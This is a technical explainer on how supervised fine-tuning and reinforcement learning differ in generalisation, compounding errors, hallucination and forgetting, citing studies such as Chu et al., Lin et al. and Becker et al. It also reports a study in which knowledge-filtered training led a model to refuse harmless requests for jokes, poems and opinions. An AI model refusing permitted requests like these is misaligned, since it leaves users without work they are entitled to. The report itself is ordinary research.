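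Even models trained on hundreds of tasks did worse when test prompts presented the task differently from all their training prompts. A model trained only on prompts with a task definition scored 45.0 on test prompts with a definition and 31.1 on test prompts with one worked example instead. A model trained only on prompts with worked examples scored 43.9 on test prompts with an example and 22.1 on those with a definition. A model trained on prompts that contained both scored 42.2 with a definition alone and 43.8 with an example alone.

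### How many instructions are enough

Real collections of tasks differ in quality, subject and difficulty as well as variety, so it is hard to tell what caused an improvement. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) therefore uses an artificial task in which the number of instructions can be controlled exactly. Each prompt contains a replacement rule and a string of letters, and the model must apply the rule to the first match. For example, applying the rule "aa → bac" to "caaba" gives "cbacba".

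They trained small networks from scratch on a million examples and changed only how those examples were divided among rules. Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, although they saw more than 3,300 examples of each rule. With 1,000 rules or more, the networks always generalised, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules. A likely reason is that a network can memorise a few hundred rules separately, while a larger set is easier to fit with a general procedure for finding and replacing.

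Training on many rules was not enough if they were all of one kind. Zhang and colleagues trained some networks only on rules about highly repetitive strings, such as "aaabbbccc". These networks could apply new rules of the same kind, but their accuracy on less repetitive strings was zero. Adding rules about repeated sequences, such as "abcabc", did not help, but adding rules about mirrored sequences as well did help when the training set had more than 500 rules in total.

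Varied inputs also reduced the number of rules the networks needed. In another test, the text to be replaced appeared between 1 and 20 times in each string. Networks trained on 500 rules got at most 7% right if the text had appeared the same number of times in every training string, and 62% if the training strings had included five different numbers of appearances. With only 200 rules, accuracy was zero whether or not the training strings varied.

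These networks had no pretraining, so the examples could not select a way of following instructions that the networks already had. The threshold of 400 rules is therefore little guide to how many instructions a language model needs. To check whether variety still matters after pretraining, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 40,000 examples of a harder task. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the replacement by shifting each letter a set number of places through the alphabet. In 40% of cases, the word to be replaced was not in the sentence, and the right answer was to copy the sentence unchanged. With few different instructions, the model learned to handle only those cases, so it could score about 40% without learning to carry out any new instructions.

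In a follow-up study, *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) found similar results with algebra. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, another open model, to rewrite expressions using a stated rule, such as the difference of two squares. With the training set fixed at 50,000 examples, the model got better at applying new rules as the number of rules in the set increased. They also trained specialist models on a chosen group of rules and tested them on more deeply nested expressions. Replacing some of a specialist's examples with examples of other rules improved its accuracy up to a point, beyond which accuracy fell because too few relevant examples remained.

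### Changing the rule after training

None of these experiments used RL. The best-known comparison of the two methods when the instruction changes is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter Meta model that accepts text and images, on two tasks, each with a text version and a version with images.

One task is the card game with a target of 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in the training prompts, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompts. Every test hand contains at least one of these cards, so the model must follow a new rule and calculate with numbers that were not in its training data.

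The other task, based on street-view images, is to navigate real city streets. The model receives directions that mention landmarks and information about what is visible at its current position, then chooses the next action. In training it turns by naming a compass direction, such as "northeast", but in the test it has to use relative directions, such as "slightly left". The prompt lists the permitted actions in both cases.

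Chu and colleagues first gave the raw model some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computing for both. In the SFT runs, the model imitated expert answers. In the RL runs, an automatic checker scored each answer and gave feedback on any errors, and the model could try again, up to five times in the card game. A correct equation earned 5 points, a valid equation with the wrong total lost 1, and most other illegal answers lost 3.

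The table shows success under the changed rule. For navigation, the figures are the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Test | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In all four tests, RL improved on the starting point and more SFT made performance worse. The per-step gain in text navigation has a larger effect on whole routes, which take about ten steps. If errors were independent, a model that got 80.8% of steps right would finish about 12% of ten-step routes, and one that got 91.8% right would finish about 43%. With images, models trained with either method completed no more than 1% of routes under the changed rule.

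The card results are less impressive because RL still failed on 85% of hands and its gain depended on how many attempts the model had. In separate runs that used equal amounts of computing, RL raised success under the new rule by 5.99 percentage points with ten attempts and by 0.48 with one.

Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. After training on black cards, RL raised success on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, RL raised success on a benchmark of routes in nine cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That benchmark has only 18 routes, so the loss from SFT is a single route, from 3 completed to 2, but the gain from RL, from 3 to 14, is too large to dismiss.

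Whether RL generalised in these experiments depended on the model it started from. In the card game, RL applied directly to the original model never improved it, because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the checker could not score. RL also failed to restore the lost ability of a navigation model that had already had too much SFT and got under 1% of steps right under the new rule. The successful text-navigation run started from a model that already got 80.8% of steps right. RL kept and improved this model's existing ability to follow the new rule, whereas further SFT nearly eliminated it.

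Chu and colleagues tried SFT on more varied card-game data, which included mistaken attempts and the checker's comments on them. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself rather than its data. But this experiment varied the attempts while keeping the rule for the face cards the same throughout training.

### A prompt that never changes

Lin and colleagues tested the other explanation, that SFT fails because the instruction in the training prompts never varies. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. For Sokoban, a search algorithm solved small puzzles to produce 3,981 examples, each pairing a position with the correct next move. For the card game, they used 10,000 demonstrations from Chu and colleagues' dataset.

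They first reproduced the original result. As SFT went on, the models came to perform well under the training instructions, but their performance under changed instructions usually rose briefly and then dropped to almost nothing. Only Qwen on the card game kept some success under new rules.

A model can fail because it cannot solve the puzzle or because it solved the puzzle under the wrong instructions. To tell these apart, Lin and colleagues measured whether each answer was valid under the new instructions, whether or not it was a good move. For example, when the new action names are numbers, any permitted number is valid but the word "up" is not. In the card game, a valid answer has to give the face cards their new values and form a legal equation. Validity was high early in SFT and then fell rapidly, so the models were losing their ability to follow the new instructions.

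Lin and colleagues then tested what the models were doing instead by building "fake" environments, in which the prompt gives the new instruction but the scoring still uses the old one. For example, a model told to answer with numbers gets credit only for "up", "down", "left" and "right". A model that follows the prompt should fail this test, while one that ignores the changed instruction should do about as well as it did in training.

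After ordinary SFT, Qwen solved 98% of normal Sokoban puzzles, 0% of those with new action names and 93% of the fake ones. For Llama, the figures were 92%, 0% and 90%. In the card game, Llama scored 71% under the training rule and 68% in the fake version. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they were following the old instructions. Qwen's card game results do not fit this explanation, since it scored 61% under the training rule but only 1% in the fake version.

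Lin and colleagues call this a frozen-prompt problem. The correct move depends on the position of the boxes, which changes from one example to the next. The list of action names is always the same, so a model can reach a low training loss without using the list. This also fits Chu and colleagues' navigation result, where a model that kept naming compass directions would fail almost every turn in the test.

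### Varying the instructions

Lin and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the training examples, and they left the SFT loss unchanged. For each Sokoban example, they picked four random words to stand for the directions, stated their meanings in the prompt and changed the demonstrated answer to match. A model could then no longer predict the answer without reading the prompt. For the card game, they trained on several sets of values for the face cards, such as counting them all as 8, all as 9, or as 7, 8 and 9.

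The table gives the share of Sokoban puzzles that Qwen solved. The column for new action names shows the lowest and highest results from three tests, which used numbers, letters and a mixture of symbols as the names. The hardest puzzles are the ten-by-ten grids with two boxes.

| Training | Original action names | New action names | Hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
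| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| SFT with chains of thought | 100% | 22–80% | 28% |
| SFT with chains of thought, varied instructions | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

With varied instructions, success under new action names rose from zero to almost the level under the original names, and success in the fake environment fell from 93% to zero. Llama improved just as much. The examples still contained only answers found by a search algorithm, so neither RL nor written reasoning can explain the change. This is strong evidence that the SFT loss does not by itself make a model ignore new instructions.

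However, varied instructions did not make the models better at Sokoban. Qwen's success rate on the hardest puzzles fell from 19% to 9%. Learning to read the list of action names does not help with planning a longer sequence of moves.

### Harder puzzles and larger numbers

For the harder puzzles, Lin and colleagues added chains of thought to the demonstrations. The intermediate steps may carry over to a larger grid even when the final answer is different. With both chains of thought and varied instructions, Qwen solved 40% of the hardest Sokoban puzzles. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought in the original comparison.

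The next table gives Llama's results on the card game, which show how much depended on this. The column for values of 11, 12 and 13 uses the same changed rule as Chu and colleagues' test.

| Training | Face cards worth 10, as in training | All worth 5 | Worth 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
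| SFT with chains of thought | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT with chains of thought, varied instructions | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Varied instructions taught the model to use a new value of 5, but they hardly helped with values of 11, 12 and 13. Llama scored only 4% in a separate test with numbers from 14 to 19, so much of the remaining difficulty seems to be arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers. The results with new action names and small card values support Lin and colleagues' claim that prompt diversity effectively resolves the instruction-following failures that Chu and colleagues reported. But on the original card test, Llama scored only 6% and Qwen 7% with varied instructions and no chains of thought.

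Chains of thought also helped with changed instructions, even when the training instructions never varied. In the card game they helped more than varied instructions, with 91% against 64% when the face cards were worth 5, possibly because a model that writes out its working can restate each card's value before calculating. Chains of thought were less reliable in Sokoban, where Qwen solved only 22% of puzzles when the action names were a mixture of symbols.

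Lin and colleagues generated the chains of thought by training Qwen3-8B with RL on each task, sampling 16 answers to every prompt and keeping the correct ones. The SFT models were therefore imitating the reasoning of RL-trained models, which raises the wider question of whether such data should count as SFT or RL. Keeping several correct answers to a prompt may also have helped, since Hou and colleagues found that SFT generalises much better when it has as many correct answers to learn from as RL does.

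### What the reply leaves open

Lin and colleagues showed that SFT can teach a model to follow a changed instruction, which rules out the strongest reading of "SFT memorizes". Their findings don't contradict the original comparison, because they reproduced its result when they trained on fixed instructions. The RL models in that comparison were also trained on a fixed rule, but they still followed new ones. At least in these tasks, then, a fixed prompt causes the failure to follow new rules when it is combined with SFT, not by itself.

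One explanation is that SFT moves the model further from its starting point, where it could still follow instructions. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for changing the weights:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the weights before SFT, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the strongest penalty tested, Llama solved between 48% and 67% of Sokoban puzzles with new action names, up from zero, but its success with the original names fell from 92% to 77%. In the card game, a much weaker penalty cut success under the training rule from 71% to 34%, and success with face cards worth 5 reached only 18%. Staying close to the original model preserved some instruction-following but made the model worse at learning the task, a problem that varied instructions largely avoided.

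RL may need varied prompts as well. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) treats overfitting to the prompt as a problem for models trained by RL. It compares RL on one prompt layout with RL on four, then tests the models on a fifth layout with different section names and order.

The claim that SFT can match or beat RL is less well supported than the claim about varied instructions. The RL runs began with ten steps of SFT on chains of thought, because the original models rarely earned any reward. Lin and colleagues report no separate RL run with varied instructions, so the RL models may have lacked an advantage that the best SFT models had. The Llama RL run in Sokoban reached only 43% even with the original action names, so it is weak evidence of how well a successful RL run would generalise. RL was better in one of the hardest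 card tests, solving 37% of five-card hands with Llama, compared with 23% for the best SFT model. For every method, Lin and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average across the tests, which probably inflates all the scores somewhat.

A fairer comparison would give both methods the same varied prompts and train SFT on demonstrations that no RL-trained model had written. If SFT still matched RL on the harder puzzles, there would be a much stronger case that data matters more than the training method. If RL still did better, varied instructions would explain only part of the original gap.

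The test would also need to change something that the training prompts had not varied. Lin and colleagues knew that the action names would change, so they could vary those names in the training prompts. A developer who trains an assistant does not know everything that users will change, and variety in one part of the prompt may not help with another. In the card game, a model trained on answers alone practised with several values up to 10 but was not prepared for a king worth 13.

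## What goes wrong when a model continues its own text

The SFT loss trains a model to predict each token after the demonstrated tokens $y^*_{<t}$, which someone else wrote, but in use the model predicts each token after its own earlier ones. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. An early mistake in an answer can leave the model continuing text unlike anything in its training data, even if the training prompts were varied and the request is familiar. The mismatch is much smaller in RL, where the model learns from its own rollouts.

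### How errors can compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) gave the standard analysis in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. They studied programs that learn to act by copying an expert, and tested their methods on a racing game and Mario Bros. A program trained only on a good driver's laps has no examples of how to steer back from the edge of the track, so once it drifts there, it may keep making mistakes.

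Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and the learner goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step as long as it is in a situation the expert would have reached. In the worst case, it gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and that mistake then costs $T-t+1$ steps, counting itself. Adding these up gives

$$\text{expected cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; T^2\varepsilon$$

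If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected cost would only be $T\varepsilon$.

If a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each token, and the first error makes every later token wrong, a 100-token answer has 4.9 wrong tokens on average and a 200-token answer has 18.8. Doubling the length therefore nearly quadruples the number of wrong tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the chance of no error is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, and the average number of wrong tokens is 368, compared with one if errors did not affect later tokens.

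Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the loss does grow with the square of the length on some problems, and they show when it doesn't. Suppose the learner has error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to, and an expert who took over after any single mistake could keep the extra loss to $u$ steps. The total extra loss is then at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u=5$, that is five steps in the 1,000-token example. If a mistake can't be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

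To get a low error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues let the learner act, asked the expert what it would have done at each point the learner reached, and added the answers to the training data. Like RL, this method, called DAgger, trains on situations the learner reaches through its own actions, but it is supervised learning and needs no reward. Exposure bias is therefore more an argument for on-policy data, which may also protect against forgetting, than for RL itself.

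### When imitation avoids the penalty

Ross and Bagnell's argument takes the error rate per step as given. SFT on whole answers minimises log loss, and the error rate it reaches can depend on how long the answers are. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate a theorem that Foster and colleagues proved in 2024. Let $P_{\hat\pi}$ be the distribution of answers from the trained model and $P_{\pi^*}$ the distribution from the demonstrator. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

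$$D_H^2\big(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi^*}\big) \;\le\; \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could have produced, and $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are the same. If a grader scores whole answers from 0 to 1, the trained model's average score is at most $D_H$ below the demonstrator's. The length of the answers does not appear in either bound.

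This result is consistent with the earlier one. Longer demonstrations contain more tokens to learn from, so the error rate per token can fall as answers get longer. If it falls in proportion to $1/T$, the chance of an error-free answer hardly changes with length.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The demonstrations are independent samples, and the test prompts come from the same source.
- Training finds the model with the lowest log loss. Foster and colleagues show that some other common losses, such as squared error, depend more on length.
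- The set of possible models does not grow with the length of the answer. Using the same weights at every position helps with this.
- One of the possible models matches the demonstrator exactly.

Even then, the bound depends on the number of possible models, so for a large network it is as useless as the earlier bound based on the number of possible weight settings. But it does show that length alone need not be a problem.

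The last condition is the least plausible, because developers often train a small model on answers from a much stronger one, whose distribution the small model may be unable to reproduce. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the penalty for length can then return. In their worst cases, one of the available models is close to the demonstrator, but minimising log loss picks a different one, whose squared distance from the demonstrator grows in proportion to the length until it reaches a ceiling. They prove that every objective that adds up a loss token by token has this weakness. Another way of choosing a model avoids it in theory but is impractical to compute. These results show that the problem can occur but don't measure how much it affects ordinary SFT.

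### Why one wrong token need not ruin an answer

The 37% figure is the chance that 1,000 tokens contain no error, not the chance that the answer is right. Yann LeCun and others have used this kind of calculation to argue that language models cannot produce long, correct texts. Such calculations assume that every token has the same independent chance of being wrong and that the model never corrects itself. But many "wrong" tokens are only clumsy synonyms, and a model can correct an arithmetic slip by redoing the sum.

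Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, based on earlier studies, that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that these largely determine whether a long answer is coherent. If 90 tokens in 1,000 matter and each has an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of getting them all right is 91%. However, the tokens that matter may also be harder to get right. If all the errors fell on those 90 tokens, each would have an error rate of about 1.1%, and the chance would drop to 37%, the same as for getting all 1,000 tokens right at 0.1% each. The argument is much stronger if the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the answer, which Arbuzov and colleagues suggest but have not measured.

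There is better evidence on whether a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with an assigned number. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without a mistake.

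Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, and a larger model did not solve the problem. We would expect this from a mixture of writers, because a page of wrong totals is evidence of a careless writer, and a model trained to predict text will tend to continue in the same way.

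Models that reasoned at length before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at even four additions in a single turn, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, managed over 100. This shows that errors need not compound when a model produces text one token at a time. The comparison can't show that learning from its own rollouts caused R1's improvement, because R1 also writes out its working, in addition to having had a lot of RL training.

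### Demonstrating facts the model does not know

Another mismatch would remain even if a model's own text never drifted from the kind it was trained on, because the person who writes a demonstration knows things that the model does not. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, argued in a talk that SFT therefore teaches models to invent facts, and Goldberg (2023) set out the argument in an essay.

The argument applies to questions the model must answer from its own knowledge, not to tasks such as summarising a text in the prompt or writing a story. Suppose a demonstration answers a factual question correctly. If the model already knows the fact, training teaches it to give answers it knows. If it doesn't, training still raises the probability of that answer. The model might memorise only that fact, which is harmless but of little use for other questions. If it generalises, it learns to give specific,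 confident answers when it has no basis for them.

The odds calculation for the mixture gives the same result. Suppose a demonstration states someone's year of birth, and the model finds 20 years equally plausible. A writer who always answers would give the demonstrated year with probability 5%, and one who admits ignorance nine times out of ten would give it with probability 0.5%. The example therefore favours the guessing writer by ten to one, even though the demonstrator looked the year up. If the model had known the year, both writers would have given it, and the example would have favoured neither.

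Adding demonstrations of "I don't know" does not easily fix this, because developers don't know which facts the model lacks. They can teach it to decline a whole category, such as questions about people, but it will then decline questions it could have answered. Goldberg adds that the problem affects anyone who trains an open model on ChatGPT's answers. The open model will learn to state facts that ChatGPT has learned but it has not, and may learn to decline questions because ChatGPT could not answer them.

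### Which rewards favour admitting ignorance

In RL the model can find out what happens when it guesses, but whether it learns to stop depends on the reward. Let a correct answer score 1, "I don't know" score $a$, and a wrong answer score $-w$. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering has the higher expected reward when

$$p - (1-p)\,w > a, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{a+w}{1+w}$$

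| Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | −3 | 80% |

The first row is the usual automatic check, which encourages guessing however unlikely the guess is to be right. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight, seven answers are "I don't know" and one is a correct guess. The guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If the guess is wrong, all eight score 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update, so this reward never discourages a guess. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the wrong guess would get −2.65 and each of the others +0.38.

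Goldberg suggests a scheme like the one in the last row, with a high score for correct answers, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors, but warns that it is hard to get right. If the score for abstaining is too high, the model will decline questions it could have answered. The scheme also needs a scorer that can tell whether an answer is true. A reward model trained on the preferences of people who did not check the facts could give its highest scores to confident, made-up answers. If the model never writes "I don't know" in its rollouts, the reward cannot reinforce it, so Goldberg proposes teaching the phrase with some SFT first.

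Goldberg concludes that truthful answers require RL, because "we don't know what the model knows". That premise is too strong, since developers can ask the base model questions and check its answers.

### Limiting demonstrations to what the model knows

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues did this in *Stick to What You Know* (August 2026), a study of what they call knowledge-aligned SFT. They started with 3,468 demonstrations from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and trained two base models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3 7B.

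Their main method, Recall Rewrite, breaks each demonstrated answer into separate claims. For every claim that depends on knowledge, GPT-5 mini writes five questions, and the base model answers each twice. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the demonstration without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen, this removed 21% of the claims that depended on knowledge and turned 302 demonstrations into refusals.

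One demonstration included the claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten times, Qwen answered 27%, which is dark matter's share of mass and energy together. The method tests what the model can recall, so it removed the sentence even though the claim was true.

Becker and colleagues compared this with three other ways of choosing the training answers. FLAME, an earlier method, uses the base model's own answers in place of demonstrations that need factual knowledge. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's answers but keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. UNIT uses the original demonstrations but removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability.

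The tests of the trained models covered 500 varied subjects, such as places, products and software, and requests for biographies of 500 people. An automatic pipeline checked each claim against web searches or Wikipedia. The table gives the results for Qwen, with refusals excluded from the share of true claims.

| Training answers | Subjects: refusals | Subjects: true claims | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: true claims | Biographies: number of true claims |
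|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 2 | 76.6% | 4 | 36.0% | 5,061 |
| FLAME | 6 | 73.0% | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 80.1% | 6 | 42.3% | 3,663 |
| UNIT | 0 | 81.2% | 3 | 45.1% | 5,043 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 84.2% | 252 | 56.2% | 2,561 |

Recall Rewrite gave the most accurate answers, but it refused half the biographies and produced about half as many true claims as ordinary SFT. A summary score called FActScore makes the gain look larger because it counts every refusal as fully accurate. The score on biographies rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but the 252 refusals alone account for about 50 of the 76.4 points.

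Most of the refusals were sensible. The ordinary SFT model answered 248 of the 252 biography requests that Recall Rewrite refused, and in 224 of those answers, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision. On the other subjects, Recall Rewrite sometimes refused when it could have given a good answer. For example, it declined to describe the drug Lovenox, although the ordinary model made 21 claims about it, all true.

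Refusals explain only part of the improvement. When both models wrote a biography, Recall Rewrite averaged 8.0 false claims, compared with 15.6 for ordinary SFT. True claims fell less, from 14.7 to 10.3. The model guesses less often, but its remaining guesses are no more reliable, and 44% of the claims in Recall Rewrite's biographies were still false.

The best evidence for Schulman's argument comes from a further experiment, in which Becker and colleagues kept the prompts and the 302 refusals in the training data the same and changed which claims the other answers contained. When all the claims in those answers that depended on knowledge were within the model's knowledge, the trained model refused to write 214 biographies, and 51.8% of the claims in the rest were true. When none of them were, it refused to write 4, and 39.1% of the claims in the rest were true. Both models were trained on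 the same refusals, so imitating refusals cannot explain the difference. However, the training answers with known claims also contained more claims on average, and the experiment did not control for this.

A mixture of half known and half unknown claims did no better than entirely unknown ones, with 39.5% true and 13 refusals, so a developer who removes only some of the unknown facts may gain little.

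Kaplan and colleagues (2026) instead attribute such hallucinations to interference, in which learning new facts disrupts the model's memory of old ones. That could explain why accuracy fell, but it does not obviously explain why the models also stopped refusing. Schulman's account better explains the loss of refusals, though both effects could be present.

FLAME's failure to improve factual accuracy by training a model on its own answers helps separate the knowledge problem from exposure bias. Those answers are much closer to the text the model will later continue, but they include the base model's errors and fabrications, and the trained model was no more accurate than after ordinary SFT. Checking the same kind of answers against Wikipedia improved accuracy. For factual accuracy, who wrote the text seems to matter less than whether its claims are true and the model can recall them.

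Preparing 3,468 examples for Qwen with Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 in GPT-5 mini fees. At that rate, a million examples would cost about $12,700, and Becker and colleagues say that large datasets will need a cheaper method. Average performance on four general benchmarks fell slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9. On one of these, a test of following precise instructions, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 54.3% because the model refused 30 of the 541 prompts. Most of the refused prompts asked for opinions or for jokes, poems or other creative writing. The rewritten training data contained refusals of a few such requests, including "Tell me a funny joke!", and the model had generalised from them.

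OLMo 3 allows a rough comparison between Recall Rewrite and RL, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. After SFT, 30.7% of its claims in biographies were true. This rose to 45.7% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 51.8% after RL with automatic checks. The OLMo model that Becker and colleagues trained with Recall Rewrite reached 47.3%, compared with 37.3% after ordinary SFT on the same prompts. On the 500 varied subjects, it scored 82.7%, compared with 78.5% for the developers' final model. The developers used different and much larger datasets, so these results do not show which method is better. Becker and colleagues also did not test whether RL would add to the gains from Recall Rewrite.

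The results show that SFT can teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, which Goldberg thought would need RL. But Recall Rewrite has a good deal in common with RL. It samples about 400,000 answers from the base model and has another model judge them. It then uses the verdicts to edit the demonstrations, whereas RL would use them to reward the answers. It also measures the model's knowledge only once, before training, while RL keeps testing the model as it changes.

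## Why reward training stays closer to the original model

Training on a model's own answers may also reduce forgetting. Any correct answer earns the reward, so a model can learn a task by becoming more likely to give the correct answers it already tends to produce. Learning to copy a demonstration may require a much larger change to the model.

### The nearest correct policy

In the three-answer example, the model starts with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for A, B and C, and only B and C are correct. A policy is the RL term for a model's probabilities over answers. Suppose training succeeds completely, so that A never appears, and let $q$ be B's share of the answers. The KL divergence from the original policy is then

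$$\mathrm{KL} = q\ln\frac{q}{0.3} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.1}$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.75$, which keeps B and C in their original ratio of 3 to 1. The minimum is $-\ln 0.4$, or about 0.92, so no policy that always answers correctly can be closer to the original model.

| Policy after training | B | C | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest correct policy | 75% | 25% | 0.92 |
| Policy gradient, once 99% of answers are correct | 95% | 4% | 1.02 |
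| B alone | 100% | 0% | 1.20 |
| C alone, as in the demonstration | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

Policy gradient, the basic form of RL, ends near the closest policy but not at it. The update to each logit is proportional to the answer's current probability, so B's logit at first rises three times as fast as C's, and B's lead grows. With very small steps and no KL penalty, B's share of the correct answers rises from 75% to 96% by the time the model is right 99% of the time. Further training slowly moves the policy towards giving only B.

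A KL penalty would stop this drift. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy. B and C have the same reward, so both probabilities grow by the same factor and their ratio stays at 3 to 1.

How far SFT moves the model depends on the demonstrations. If they had all shown B, SFT would have ended at 1.20, and if they had shown B and C in a ratio of 3 to 1, it would have ended at 0.92. SFT can therefore stay as close to the original model as RL does, but its loss does not favour demonstrations close to what the model already does.

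### Distance and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues used the name "RL's Razor" for the idea that on-policy RL favours solutions near the original model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs SFT and GRPO reached between learning the new task and keeping older abilities.

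As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on older abilities hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply after mathematics training. Repeating the SFT runs on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters did not improve this trade-off. Both methods used the same prompts, but RL with GRPO sampled 64 answers to each prompt, while SFT on mathematics and chemistry used one answer from a stronger model.

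Shenfeld and colleagues needed many complete training runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they used a small network that reads handwritten digits. A label counted as correct if it was an even digit for an image of an even digit, or an odd digit for an odd one, so many different policies were fully correct. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while RL could lead to any labels of the right parity.

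On the digit task, forgetting rose with KL divergence along the same curve for SFT and RL runs, and this curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

The digit network forgot less than the RL networks when trained by SFT on labels sampled from the correct policy nearest to the original network. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. In this small setting, SFT caused no more forgetting than RL when its labels were close to what the network already produced.

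A further experiment used the chemistry task to compare four training methods:

- GRPO, which learns from the model's own right and wrong answers.
- A simpler form of RL that learns only from the model's own right answers.
- SFT on another model's right answers.
- SimPO, which learns from pairs of right and wrong answers written by other models.

The two on-policy methods gave similar results, and both led to less forgetting and smaller KL divergence than the other two. Learning from wrong answers therefore does not explain RL's advantage. The policy gradient formula predicts this, because subtracting the average reward from every answer's reward does not change the expected update for a prompt.

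The best predictor in these experiments was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over answers from the original model instead of the trained one, as the KL divergence in the table above does. In the three-answer example, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ is infinite for every fully correct policy, because the original model often gives A and the trained one never does. The version in the table explained 93% of the variation for the digit network, so the choice mattered little there.

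### What the theorem assumes

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that policy gradient converges to the nearest correct policy. They treat training as two repeated steps. The first removes the current policy's wrong answers and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which gives the correct policy closest to the current one. The second fits the model to that policy. In the three-answer example, one round of both steps gives the 75 to 25 split.

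A real policy gradient update moves the policy only a little way towards the target. The next target is then calculated from the new probabilities, in which B's share is slightly larger, and repeated updates bring the policy to 96 to 4.

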